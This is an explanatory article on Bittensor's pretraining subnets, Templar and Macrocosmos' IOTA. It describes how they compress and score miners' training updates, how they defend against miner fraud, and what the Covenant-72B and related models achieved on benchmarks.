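# Bittensor's pretraining subnets: Templar, Macrocosmos and the evidence on their results

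## What a pretraining subnet is and what makes the task hard

Bittensor is a blockchain, a shared public ledger with its own currency, that pays people for computing work on artificial intelligence. It consists of markets called subnets, each with its own task, participants and scoring rules. A few subnets pay strangers to pretrain language models together over the internet. The best known are Templar, which the company Covenant AI ran on Subnet 3 until April 2026, and Subnet 9, which the company Macrocosmos runs and now calls IOTA.

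Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage in making a language model. The model uses a large collection of numbers, its parameters, to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. At the start the parameters are random and the guesses worthless. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's guesses with the actual next tokens, and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of these updates produce a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning on example conversations turns the base model into an assistant and takes far less computation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026)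 reports that the largest model to come out of Templar was pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 14.8 billion.

The cost of this stage is the main argument for doing it on a subnet. *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3.1 models as examples. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1.46 million hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million, or about 3,500 years on a single chip. Only very large companies can pay for that. The paper proposes that a cryptocurrency could instead subsidise the work and draw in hardware that no single organisation owns.

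### How Bittensor pays for work

According to Fortune (2025), Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply Bitcoin's mechanics to AI. Bittensor pays computer owners for AI computations in a currency called TAO, whereas Bitcoin pays them for processing and securing transactions. Any computer can instantly verify a Bitcoin miner's work, but there is no such quick check for a contribution to a language model, so Bittensor needs people to judge the work.

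Bittensor's *The network* describes three kinds of participant in each subnet. The owner registers the subnet and defines what it rewards. Miners supply the hardware and do the work, in this case training. Validators check and score what the miners deliver. A validator needs stake, meaning tokens that the validator or its backers have committed to it, and only the validators with the most stake (at most 128, by default) may submit scores. Miners don't need stake. The pretraining subnets are permissionless, meaning anyone who registers can mine without approval. A system that admits only a list of vetted participants is called "whitelisted".

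All the training happens off the chain. The blockchain records who takes part, collects the validators' scores and pays out tokens, but it does not test the models. Whether a subnet rewards good training depends on the scoring rules its owner wrote and how honestly the validators apply them.

The payments, called emissions, are newly issued tokens. Since December 2025 the chain has issued half a TAO every 12 seconds, roughly 3,600 a day for the whole network, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Since June 2026 it has divided these among the subnets by the smoothed market price of each subnet's own token, known as alpha. For the seven months before that, the shares were based on the net flow of TAO that holders staked in each subnet, as Bittensor's *Emission* explains. The TAO goes into a pool where people trade it against alpha, and the participants receive their pay in alpha. A miner's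 reward therefore depends on the market price of that subnet's token, which may or may not reflect the quality of the model.

Within a subnet, 18% of the alpha goes to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and their backers. By default, payouts occur about every 72 minutes, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* procedure uses the validators' scores to calculate them. For each miner, it finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and reduces any higher score to that level. It then weights each resulting score by the stake of the validator who gave it, and divides the miners' 41% in proportion to each miner's weighted total. A validator with little stake therefore cannot greatly increase a miner's pay by overrating its work, although a group with half the stake could. Because the procedure measures only agreement, it would still base payouts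 on faulty results if all the validators ran the same faulty test.

### Slow links, unsteady machines and strangers

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists three difficulties that decentralized training faces and a data centre does not: low bandwidth, a mix of machines that are not always available, and trust. It regards bandwidth as the most serious.

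Shared training is hard because the machines have to exchange very large messages. In the simplest form, every machine holds the whole model, computes a gradient on its own batch of text, and averages that gradient with everyone else's before each update. A gradient contains one number for every parameter. Epoch AI gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or some 235,000 updates. For each update, a machine has to send 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receive as many, which takes about eight days at 60 Mb/s, a typical upload speed for a home connection. The transfers alone would take about 5,000 years over the whole run.

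Data centres avoid this problem with faster links. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) gives typical speeds of 50 to 200 Mb/s for internet connections and 200 Gb/s or more for the InfiniBand links between data-centre machines, which makes the latter at least a thousand times as fast. Participants on the internet therefore have to exchange data less often or send less each time. Epoch AI points to DiLoCo, a method published by Douillard and colleagues in 2023, in which each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before it exchanges anything. In the example above, this would cut the time from 5,000 years to about ten, which is still far too long, so the messages have to shrink as well.

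Training on a subnet is also harder than in a data centre, where the chips are alike and one operator controls them all. A miner may have a slower chip than the others, lose its connection, or leave for a subnet that pays better. The others must either wait for it or carry on without its work, and its replacement needs an up-to-date copy of the parameters before contributing anything. Bittensor's rules also cause some turnover. A subnet has 256 places by default, and when all are full, each new registration replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial protection period has ended.

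The third difficulty is that paying miners also attracts people who want the money without doing the training. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple frauds. A miner can copy an update that another miner has just uploaded and submit it as its own, or register several times and submit the same work under each name. A saboteur can also wreck the shared model if a single enormous update gets into the average. Miners who change their code to earn more may submit harmful updates by accident.

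Other groups avoided most of this by choosing their participants. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, two earlier models trained over the internet, both relied on whitelisted contributors. Epoch AI expects that neither unreliable machines nor trust will ultimately prevent training at scale. It can point to earlier systems that coped with unreliable machines, but it offers no separate argument about trust, and the subnets' experience gives some reason for caution. Cruz recalls in *Orion-100B* that when Macrocosmos first opened IOTA to everyone, the system "fell over almost immediately" under a combination of overload and deliberate attacks.

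### Three ways to divide the work

The subnets have tried three answers, and each eases some of these difficulties at the price of others.

The simplest kind of pretraining subnet is a contest between whole models, which Subnet 9 ran from 2024. Every miner trained a model alone and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Validators downloaded the entries and measured their loss on text drawn at random from a huge public collection, so that miners could not memorise the test. The scoring formula gave about 96% of the weight to the best model. Because anyone could download the leading model, change it slightly and resubmit it, a newer entry had to beat an older one by a set margin.

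When miners compete by each training their own model, they need little bandwidth, and a miner who drops out doesn't disrupt the others. Macrocosmos and colleagues distinguished this "decentralized competition" from "decentralized training", in which miners train a model jointly. In a competition, no model can be larger than one miner can train alone, and most of the losers' computing is wasted. Quinque and colleagues add that the winner-takes-all reward encouraged miners to hoard their models.

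Subnet 3 returned to the idea in 2026 under the name Teutonic, with Steeves behind it. According to TAO Daily, a news site that covers Bittensor, the first model to beat went up on 13 April, and the reigning "king" collected all of the subnet's emissions. Miners train challengers from the current king, using whatever data and hardware they like. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' public description of the model, explains that a challenger replaces the king only if its loss is lower than the king's on the same text by a required margin, with a statistical test to rule out luck. Each winner builds on the last, so the work of many miners accumulates, but in sequence rather than in parallel.

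Templar used data parallelism, in which every miner holds the whole model and trains on different data, as in the 5,000-year example, but with far less traffic. In the Covenant-72B run, each miner made a number of updates on its own machine, called inner steps, and then calculated the difference between its copy and the shared model it had started from. This difference is called the pseudo-gradient. The miners exchanged pseudo-gradients, averaged them and applied the result, so that they all held the same model again. A block of inner steps followed by one exchange is called a round. Templar compressed the pseudo-gradients with a method called SparseLoCo, and validators scored them with a method called Gauntlet.

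This arrangement copes well when miners leave, because each can work through its share of the data without the others. But it needs a lot of memory, because each machine has to store all the parameters, plus other numbers that the training program keeps for each one. For Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, Lidin and colleagues expected every miner to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, who writes for Macrocosmos, a rival, estimates that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour, and argues that although the protocol is permissionless, almost nobody can join such a run in practice. Cruz also observes that data parallelism only makes training faster, since any one of the miners could train the same model alone, given enough time.

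IOTA, which replaced the contest on Subnet 9, uses pipeline parallelism, in which each miner holds only some of the model's layers. The miners with the first layers process the text and pass their intermediate results, called activations, to the miners with the next layers, and so on until the miners with the last layers compute the loss. The miners then pass gradients back along the same chain. Several miners hold copies of each group of layers and periodically merge them, so IOTA also uses some data parallelism. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns the layers and sets the timing.

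The size of the model can now grow with the number of participants, and one ordinary graphics card may be enough to take part. But miners depend on each other far more closely, because activations have to cross the internet during every training step rather than once per round, and one slow machine can hold up all those behind it. Bigger models spend relatively less of their time on communication, which helps a little. Epoch AI notes that widening a model increases the traffic in proportion to its width but the computing with the square of the width. Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different* ranks the pipeline as the most efficient of the three designs, but the company was promoting its own system and the comparison contains no measurements.

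### The sequence of events

- August 2024: Macrocosmos and its partners published their account of the Subnet 9 contests and began to run contests for several model sizes at once.
- May 2025: Templar's developers reported on Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that Lidin and colleagues described as, to their knowledge, the first truly permissionless pretraining run of a language model.
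- June 2025: Macrocosmos launched IOTA on Subnet 9, aiming at a model with 15 billion parameters split into five groups of layers.
- March 2026: Covenant AI published its report on Covenant-72B, which miners on Subnet 3 had trained by data parallelism.
- April 2026: Covenant AI announced on the 9th that it was leaving Bittensor, after a dispute with Steeves over control of the network that The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported the same evening.
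- June 2026: By this month Macrocosmos had reported on Orion-100B, a pipeline run of about two days on 48 rented chips in the United States, with permissionless participation left for later.
- August 2026: The makers of Teutonic released Teutonic-I, a base model from a contest that had run on Subnet 3 from 2 June to 10 August.

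## How updates are compressed, shared and scored: the papers and their controlled tests

Templar compresses updates with SparseLoCo and scores them with Gauntlet, which come from separate papers. Macrocosmos developed its own methods for IOTA. The controlled tests of all these methods used small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters and most with 2 billion or fewer.

### One round of SparseLoCo

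*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) combines two ways of saving bandwidth. Miners exchange updates only occasionally, as in DiLoCo, and send only a small part of each update.

In the Covenant-72B run, a round had 30 inner steps, which each miner computed with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and θ′ for the miner's own parameters after the last inner step, the pseudo-gradient is

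Δ = θ − θ′

Sending all of Δ would mean sending 72 billion numbers. Each miner therefore keeps an error buffer, e, which holds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds. It shrinks the old contents of the buffer by 5%, adds Δ, and cuts the result into chunks of 4,096 values. From each chunk it takes the 64 values furthest from zero and rounds them to 2 bits, which allows four different levels. These values form the message, m, and everything else goes back into the buffer, including the rounding error:

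m = Q(Top-64(0.95e + Δ))

new e = 0.95e + Δ − m

Top-64 stands for the selection within each chunk and Q for the rounding. This technique, error feedback, gives small but persistent changes a chance to be sent. If a parameter moves by the same small amount every round, the buffer can build up to 20 times that amount, and the miner has probably sent it by then.

Each miner then downloads the messages of the R miners selected for the round, averages them, and subtracts the average from the parameters it started with:

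new θ = θ − α × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_R) / R

The step size α was 1 for most of the run.

Each transmitted value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position among the 4,096 in the chunk. The 64 values sent from each chunk therefore take 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits. Sending the whole chunk at full precision would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. For 72 billion parameters, the message shrinks from about 290 GB to about 2 GB. Positions make up most of the compressed message. Sarfi and colleagues wrote a more compact encoding for them and found that it barely slowed training, but in the Covenant-72B report Lidin and colleagues judged such encodings too slow and kept the 12 bits.

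Miners exchange messages through cloud storage instead of connecting to each other directly. Each one uploads its message to its own storage space at Cloudflare and publishes the reading key on the blockchain. This avoids firewall problems and gives every upload a reliable timestamp, but it makes the run depend on Cloudflare.

Uploading 2 GB is manageable, but with 20 miners each must also download the other 19 messages, or nearly 40 GB per round. Sarfi and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 miners, and report that their test machine never exceeded 500 Mb/s for downloads or 110 Mb/s for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile with messages of this size, since downloading 40 GB at 500 Mb/s takes over ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as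 fast, but few homes have a connection that fast.

### The comparison with DiLoCo

DiLoCo sends the entire pseudo-gradient and uses momentum, which adds a fading share of previous updates to each new update of the shared model. Sarfi and colleagues found that simply dropping the small values from DiLoCo's messages made the model much worse. They suspect that momentum keeps pushing the model in the direction of the few large values that are sent.

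SparseLoCo drops the momentum and uses the error buffer in its place. To show that a buffer can do this, the SparseLoCo paper reports tests in which a model with 512 million parameters was trained using several versions of DiLoCo. The final loss was 2.760 with ordinary momentum, 2.868 without momentum, and 2.761 when each worker kept its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the entries after every round. This deletion is similar to how SparseLoCo removes values from its error buffer once it has sent them.

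They then compared the complete methods on 10 billion tokens, with eight workers. The final losses were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Share of values sent | 15 inner steps | 50 inner steps | 100 inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, exchanging after every step | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
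| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| SparseLoCo | 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |

SparseLoCo can beat DiLoCo at each of these intervals, but only if workers send more values when they exchange less often. Covenant-72B's miners exchanged every 30 inner steps and sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%. At that share, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo with 15 inner steps and lost to it with 50. The saving in bandwidth is much clearer. With 15 inner steps and 3.12% of values sent, a worker sent 17 MB per exchange, compared with 512 MB for DiLoCo.

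Further tests supported individual parts of the design. Choosing at random which values to send raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding to 2 bits did not measurably raise the loss, but rounding to 1 bit raised it to 4.79. On links limited to 300 Mb/s, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner.

The largest comparison used a 2-billion-parameter model, 16 workers and 50 inner steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36 while sending 6.25% of the values, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for AdamW. Covenant-72B is 36 times as large, and Sarfi and colleagues considered a matched comparison at that size impractical because of the cost. The evidence that SparseLoCo scales therefore comes from a live run without a control.

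### Gauntlet: scoring by improvement

SparseLoCo assumes that every message comes from real training. To find out whether it does, a Gauntlet validator applies a miner's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better. Lidin and colleagues define the LossScore as

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔ, D)

where L(θ, D) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on a sample of text, D, and s is the size of the trial step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, for example, the miner scores 0.002. The trial step is smaller than the one used in training, because a single miner's update is noisier than the average of many, and with a large step even a useful update can make the loss worse.

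These scores vary widely from one round to the next, and a validator has time to test only a few miners each round (five in the Templar-1B run). Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the miners tested together. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a rating for every miner over successive rounds.

A copied update could still earn a good rating, because it improves the model just as much as the original. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own portion of the training data every round. The validator calculates the LossScore twice, on the miner's assigned text and on random text. A miner that trained on its assignment should usually do better on the assigned text. The validator keeps a running average, μ, of the results:

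new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

The constant γ determines how slowly old results lose weight. A miner that copies another's update has not trained on its own assignment, so the +1s and −1s roughly cancel and μ stays near zero. The same happens to someone who registers several times and submits one update under each registration, because each has a different assignment.

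The validator also runs checks that take less compute on a larger group of miners. An update must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. The miner must also send two values from each block of its parameters, which the validator uses to estimate how far the miner's copy of the model has drifted from the validator's. A drift of more than about three updates counts as a failure. Any failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

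A miner's final score is μ times its rating. To turn the scores into pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each one, squares the result, and divides by the total:

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of all such squares

If three miners score 3, 2 and 1, subtracting the lowest score leaves 2, 1 and 0, and squaring gives 4, 1 and 0, so the miners receive 80%, 20% and nothing. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten graphics cards would earn more from one excellent update than from ten mediocre ones. But because the lowest score is subtracted, the last-placed miner gains when someone worse joins. If a fourth miner joins with a score of 0, the shares become 64%, 29%, 7% and nothing. In principle, the owner of a weak miner could profit by registering an even weaker one.

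### How well Gauntlet resists cheating

Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in a simulation with three miners. One trained on the default 400,000 tokens per round and another on 800,000. The third stopped for three rounds early on, then continued from its outdated copy of the model. The LossScores fluctuated, but the ratings soon placed the miner with more data above the default one and the outdated miner below it. This supports the use of rankings, but the simulation didn't include miners that copied others' work or tried to damage the model.

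Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may miss some malicious miners, and that one bad update can do harm before the sender's score falls. In the Templar-1B run, Gauntlet guarded against enormous updates by scaling all updates to the same size before averaging them. It then applied only the sign of each averaged value, so every parameter moved by the same amount. The researchers found that the scaling greatly reduced the damage from faulty miners and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

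The validator with the most stake also has a good deal of control, because it publishes the list of miners whose updates count and supplies the saved models that new miners start from. Yuma Consensus limits how much a single validator can distort the payouts, but it doesn't check the list or the saved models.

Lidin and colleagues changed several of Gauntlet's rules for Covenant-72B. SparseLoCo uses the size of each averaged value as well as its sign, so a miner with a large update could dominate the average. To prevent this, Gauntlet scaled each update relative to the median size. It also gave a negative score to any miner whose update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that miner. Miners' assignments could overlap, which may have weakened this test for copying, because a copied update could include training on some of the copier's own text. Gauntlet kept more miners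 active than the 20 it could include in a round, so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out.

Templar also reduced what miners could earn. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet destroyed half of the miners' emissions during the 72B run. After the run it destroyed 95% and paid the rest to the leading miner in a contest called Crusades, or destroyed everything if it detected gaming. TAO Daily says the aim was to concentrate rewards on genuine optimisation work, since there was no full model to train between runs and so no reason to pay every miner.

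### IOTA: scoring by repetition

IOTA's validators check whether a miner did its assigned work, not whether that work improved the model. In the design by Quinque and colleagues, miners exchange activations and gradients through shared storage. Once enough miners have processed a minimum number of batches, IOTA's central orchestrator tells those miners to merge their work with others on the same layers, so the group does not have to wait for its slowest members. From time to time, miners synchronise fully by sharing their complete parameters without compression. New miners can join only at these points.

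Between two full synchronisations, a validator picks a miner at random, starts from the same parameters, and repeats part of its training. It then compares its own activations with the miner's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The comparison has to allow for some difference because either side may have skipped a batch. Miners don't know when a validator is checking them, so they can't behave well only during checks. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so a miner that multiplied all its activations by ten would pass if this were the only check.

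Each miner is paid in proportion to the number of backward passes it has completed. Each score counts in full for a fixed period and then expires. If scores last 10 hours and the miners synchronise every half hour, a miner holds about 20 scores at a time. With far fewer, its pay would vary widely by chance. Quinque and colleagues concluded from simulations that IOTA would have to synchronise several times an hour to keep the period under 10 hours, even though every synchronisation moves a lot of data. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, part of the subnet's documentation, also describes sharing emissions by contribution and allows for miners to be removed from the run.

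### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients because an error at one boundary passes through all the later layers, and no error buffer makes up for it in the next round.

Quinque and colleagues added narrow layers, or bottlenecks, at the boundaries between miners. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model normally sends 2,048 numbers of 32 bits for each token. The bottleneck reduces this to 32 numbers of 16 bits, 128 times less data. Earlier bottlenecks had slowed learning, which Quinque and colleagues blamed mainly on broken residual connections. These connections add each layer's result to a running copy of its input, which helps the training signal travel back through many layers. The new design lets part of this copy bypass the bottleneck. With three bottlenecks and up to 400 million tokens, they saw "no significant loss in convergence", but called the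 result preliminary and wanted tests on up to 100 billion tokens.

Longer tests of a related design did find a drawback. In *ResBM*, also from Macrocosmos, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model, split into eight stages, on about 5 billion tokens, with the links between stages limited to 80 Mb/s. Their residual bottleneck carries a small part of the running copy across each boundary and adds a learned summary of the layer's output. They compared it with uncompressed training and two other compression methods, at compression of about 100 and 128 times.

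Every method tested had a higher loss than uncompressed training. ResBM's gap settled at about 0.24 to 0.30 in the models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters, while the gap for its closest competitor, Subspace Models, grew to between 0.40 and 0.45. A gap of 0.25 means the model gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on average (geometric mean). With an older bottleneck design that interrupts the running copy, the eight-stage model hardly learned when trained with AdamW.

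The gap shrinks when the model has fewer boundaries. In an 8-billion-parameter model with seven stages, most of them containing several layers, the gap was about 0.15 after 11 billion tokens, compared with 0.19 for Subspace Models. A better training algorithm can also offset the gap. Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed model with Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, and it caught up with the uncompressed AdamW model after 17 billion tokens at the lower compression and 26 billion at the higher. It still trailed the uncompressed model trained with Muon.

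In return, training becomes possible on slow links. At 80 Mb/s, the compressed 2-billion-parameter model processed 21,600 tokens per second, compared with about 220 for the uncompressed one. But each configuration ran only once, on a single set of data-centre chips with simulated links, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method works with mixed hardware or when miners leave or cheat.

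### Merging the work and finding bad miners

Miners with the same layers have to average their parameters, and someone could cheat at this stage too. Quinque and colleagues proposed a version of Butterfly All-Reduce that splits the parameters into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners and assigns one piece to each pair. Both miners in a pair average their piece over the whole group and upload the result. If their results differ, at least one is wrong.

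With 50 miners, the parameters are split into 1,225 pieces, one for each pair of miners. In a demonstration with 10 deceptive miners, all 10 stood out because they disagreed with many of their partners. The scheme also tolerates failures, since a piece is lost only if both its miners fail. If 5 of the 50 drop out, more than 99% of the parameters survive. Each miner transfers a little over four times the size of its own parameters, regardless of the number of miners.

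Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude, because each knows only which pieces it has received. That protection is weaker if one person runs several miners and compares their assignments. Someone running 10 of the 50 miners would control both copies of 45 pieces, or 3.7% of the total, and could submit matching false answers for them.

Their other proposal, CLASP, looks for miners who damage the activations. The orchestrator sends each batch of text along a random path through the miners and records the final loss. A miner whose batches have an unusually high average loss becomes a suspect. To illustrate this, they simulated five layers of five miners instead of training a language model. They drew losses at random around 4.5 and assumed that a malicious miner would raise them by 10%.

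With one bad miner, for example, that miner's average loss would be 4.95. Honest miners in other layers would average 4.59, because a fifth of their batches would also pass through the bad miner. Those in the same layer would average 4.5, because none of their batches would. This shows how CLASP could separate the miners, but the size of the damage was assumed. The method also requires truthful loss reports and no collusion between layers. Macrocosmos left it out of the first release of IOTA.

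### Paying for improvement or for reproducible work

A Templar miner can use extra data, faster code or different settings, and earns more under Gauntlet if the resulting update scores better. Miners therefore have a reason to improve the training method as well as supply computing power. But they may optimize for the score rather than the final model. The LossScore measures an update's immediate effect on a small sample of text, and the update that scores best now may not lead to the best model after thousands of rounds. A lower loss also does not prove that the update contains nothing harmful.

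IOTA's recomputation leaves less room for this kind of gaming because the miner has to match a known procedure. It also makes more work for validators, who must repeat the training rather than just measure the loss before and after. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that miners could not innovate in their algorithms under the first design. A miner with a better way to train its layers would fail the comparison, so improvements to the training method had to come from Macrocosmos.

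## What the live runs produced

Researchers ran most of the controlled tests on their own machines. The live runs involved outside participants working for tokens, but they were too expensive to repeat with one thing changed, so it is harder to tell what caused their results. The teams behind the subnets also made nearly all the measurements themselves.

### Subnet 9's contests

Contests between whole models began on Subnet 9 in November 2023, according to Macrocosmos and colleagues. The size limit rose from 186 million parameters to 700 million and then to about 7 billion. In August 2024, separate contests opened for models of 700 million, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Macrocosmos scheduled another for 14 billion.

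Validators compared the entries in pairs, one batch of text at a time, and ranked them by the share of comparisons they won. To win a comparison, a newer model had to beat the older one's perplexity by 0.5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

Macrocosmos and colleagues then measured the best models on three collections of text (lower is better):

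| Model | Parameters | Wikitext-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 700M contest | 0.77 billion | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.50 |
| Best of the 7B contest | 6.9 billion | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.9 billion | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

The smaller winner clearly beat GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its lead was widest on Falcon RefinedWeb, the dataset validators used to score that contest. The larger winner beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb-Edu, which had by then become the scoring dataset, and lost to Mistral-7B on all three datasets. The paper's conclusion that the larger winner matched Falcon-7B on every test is therefore overstated. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and the paper's formula does not correct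 for this.

The contests got miners to compete, and Macrocosmos and colleagues estimate that the miners earned about $5 million in total. But the competition also gave miners a reason to stop others from building on their work. One known trick was to rescale some of a model's parameters so that it still predicted text well but broke down when anyone tried to train it further.

### Templar-1B

In the Templar-1B run, miners jointly trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on text from FineWeb-Edu for 20,000 rounds. Each round, they averaged the updates from the 15 miners with the highest Gauntlet scores. They compressed these updates with DeMo, which predates SparseLoCo.

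Lidin and colleagues gave miners a training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round. Each round was long enough for a single H100 to process more, and miners could change the program. For comparison, they trained a similar model with AdamW, using 15 workers that each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per round, or 120 billion tokens over the whole run.

Templar-1B and the AdamW model scored almost the same. Both got 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Templar-1B scored 71.4% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the AdamW model scored 71.9%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Templar-1B scored 59.2% and the AdamW model 58.9%.

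The Templar-1B run shows that strangers could train a working model together, but not how efficiently, because nobody knows how much text they used. Lidin and colleagues estimate between 100 and 200 billion tokens. At the low end, Templar-1B matched the AdamW model with 17% less data, and at the high end it needed 67% more. Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's in the first half of the run, which the researchers took as a sign that miners were processing extra data or tuning their settings to earn more.

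### Covenant-72B: the run

The 72-billion-parameter run began on 12 September 2025, after practice runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report.

On average, 24.4 miners were active in a round, and 16.9 of a possible 20 contributed to the shared model. Each miner used eight B200 chips, so a typical update involved about 135 chips. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different miner IDs over the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change owners. But one person can register several IDs, so there could have been fewer than 70 people.

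The total of 1.1 trillion training tokens is also an estimate. Covenant AI calculated it from the number of miners and the amount of text each should have processed, with a correction for failed uploads. Each miner was meant to process 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per inner step. With 30 steps per round and an average of 16.9 miners, the 6,190 rounds come to 1.23 trillion tokens before the correction. At about 21 minutes per round, they would take 91 days without interruptions. Cruz estimates that a machine with eight B200s costs $50 an hour. At that rate, renting an average of 24.4 active machines for 91 days would cost about $2.7 million.

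The run needed close attention from its organisers. Covenant AI reported that validators had run out of memory, which could leave miners with outdated copies of the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each inner step, was supposed to fall steadily. But fewer miners took part than the team had planned for, so after about 80,000 inner steps the team held the rate constant for 13,500 steps to give the model time to reach its token target. When the loss stopped improving around step 110,000, the team cut each shared update to 65% of its previous size, which Lidin and colleagues found helped.

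The paper reports a compute utilization of 94.5%, which is the share of clock time that miners spent training. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. Prime Intellect's earlier model, INTELLECT-1, was about a seventh of the size, but its utilization was 82.1%, with 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of communication.

As in the SparseLoCo tests, the 70-second delay does not match the stated link speeds. At those speeds, a miner would need about 2.4 minutes to upload its message and 10 minutes to download the others, cutting utilization to about 62%. Lidin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Covenant AI reported a communication overhead of about 6% early in the run, so the short delay may well be real and the stated speeds wrong. If so, the run is weaker evidence that ordinary internet connections are enough.

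### Covenant-72B: the model

Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with two models of similar size from conventional data centres: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and K2, from the open-source project LLM360 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The scores are percentages of correct answers, without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
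| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models overall, somewhat better on school and exam questions and somewhat worse on everyday language. It was trained on little more than half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. But the models used different training data, which can easily account for gaps of this size, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge.

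At the end of the run, the miners trained Covenant-72B for 90 rounds on a special mix of text. About 27% of it was instructions, and the rest included code, mathematics and synthetic web pages. This phase used only 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3% of the total, but it raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 62.5 to 67.1. Its HellaSwag score fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.6. Before this phase, Covenant-72B was behind both LLaMA-2-70B and K2 on MMLU, so its final lead on that exam owes a lot to the choice of data at the end.

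Covenant AI fine-tuned the model for chat separately, after the run. The chat version scored 64.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 45.5% for K2's chat version and 40.7% for LLaMA-2-70B's. It also led on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 26.3% against 19.1% and 10.7%.

It was weaker at multi-step reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it scored 63.9%, against 79.0% for K2's chat version. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.0%, against 69.8% for K2 and 63.2% for LLaMA-2-70B. On MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, it scored 39.7%, slightly below the 40.2% of LLaMA-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model.

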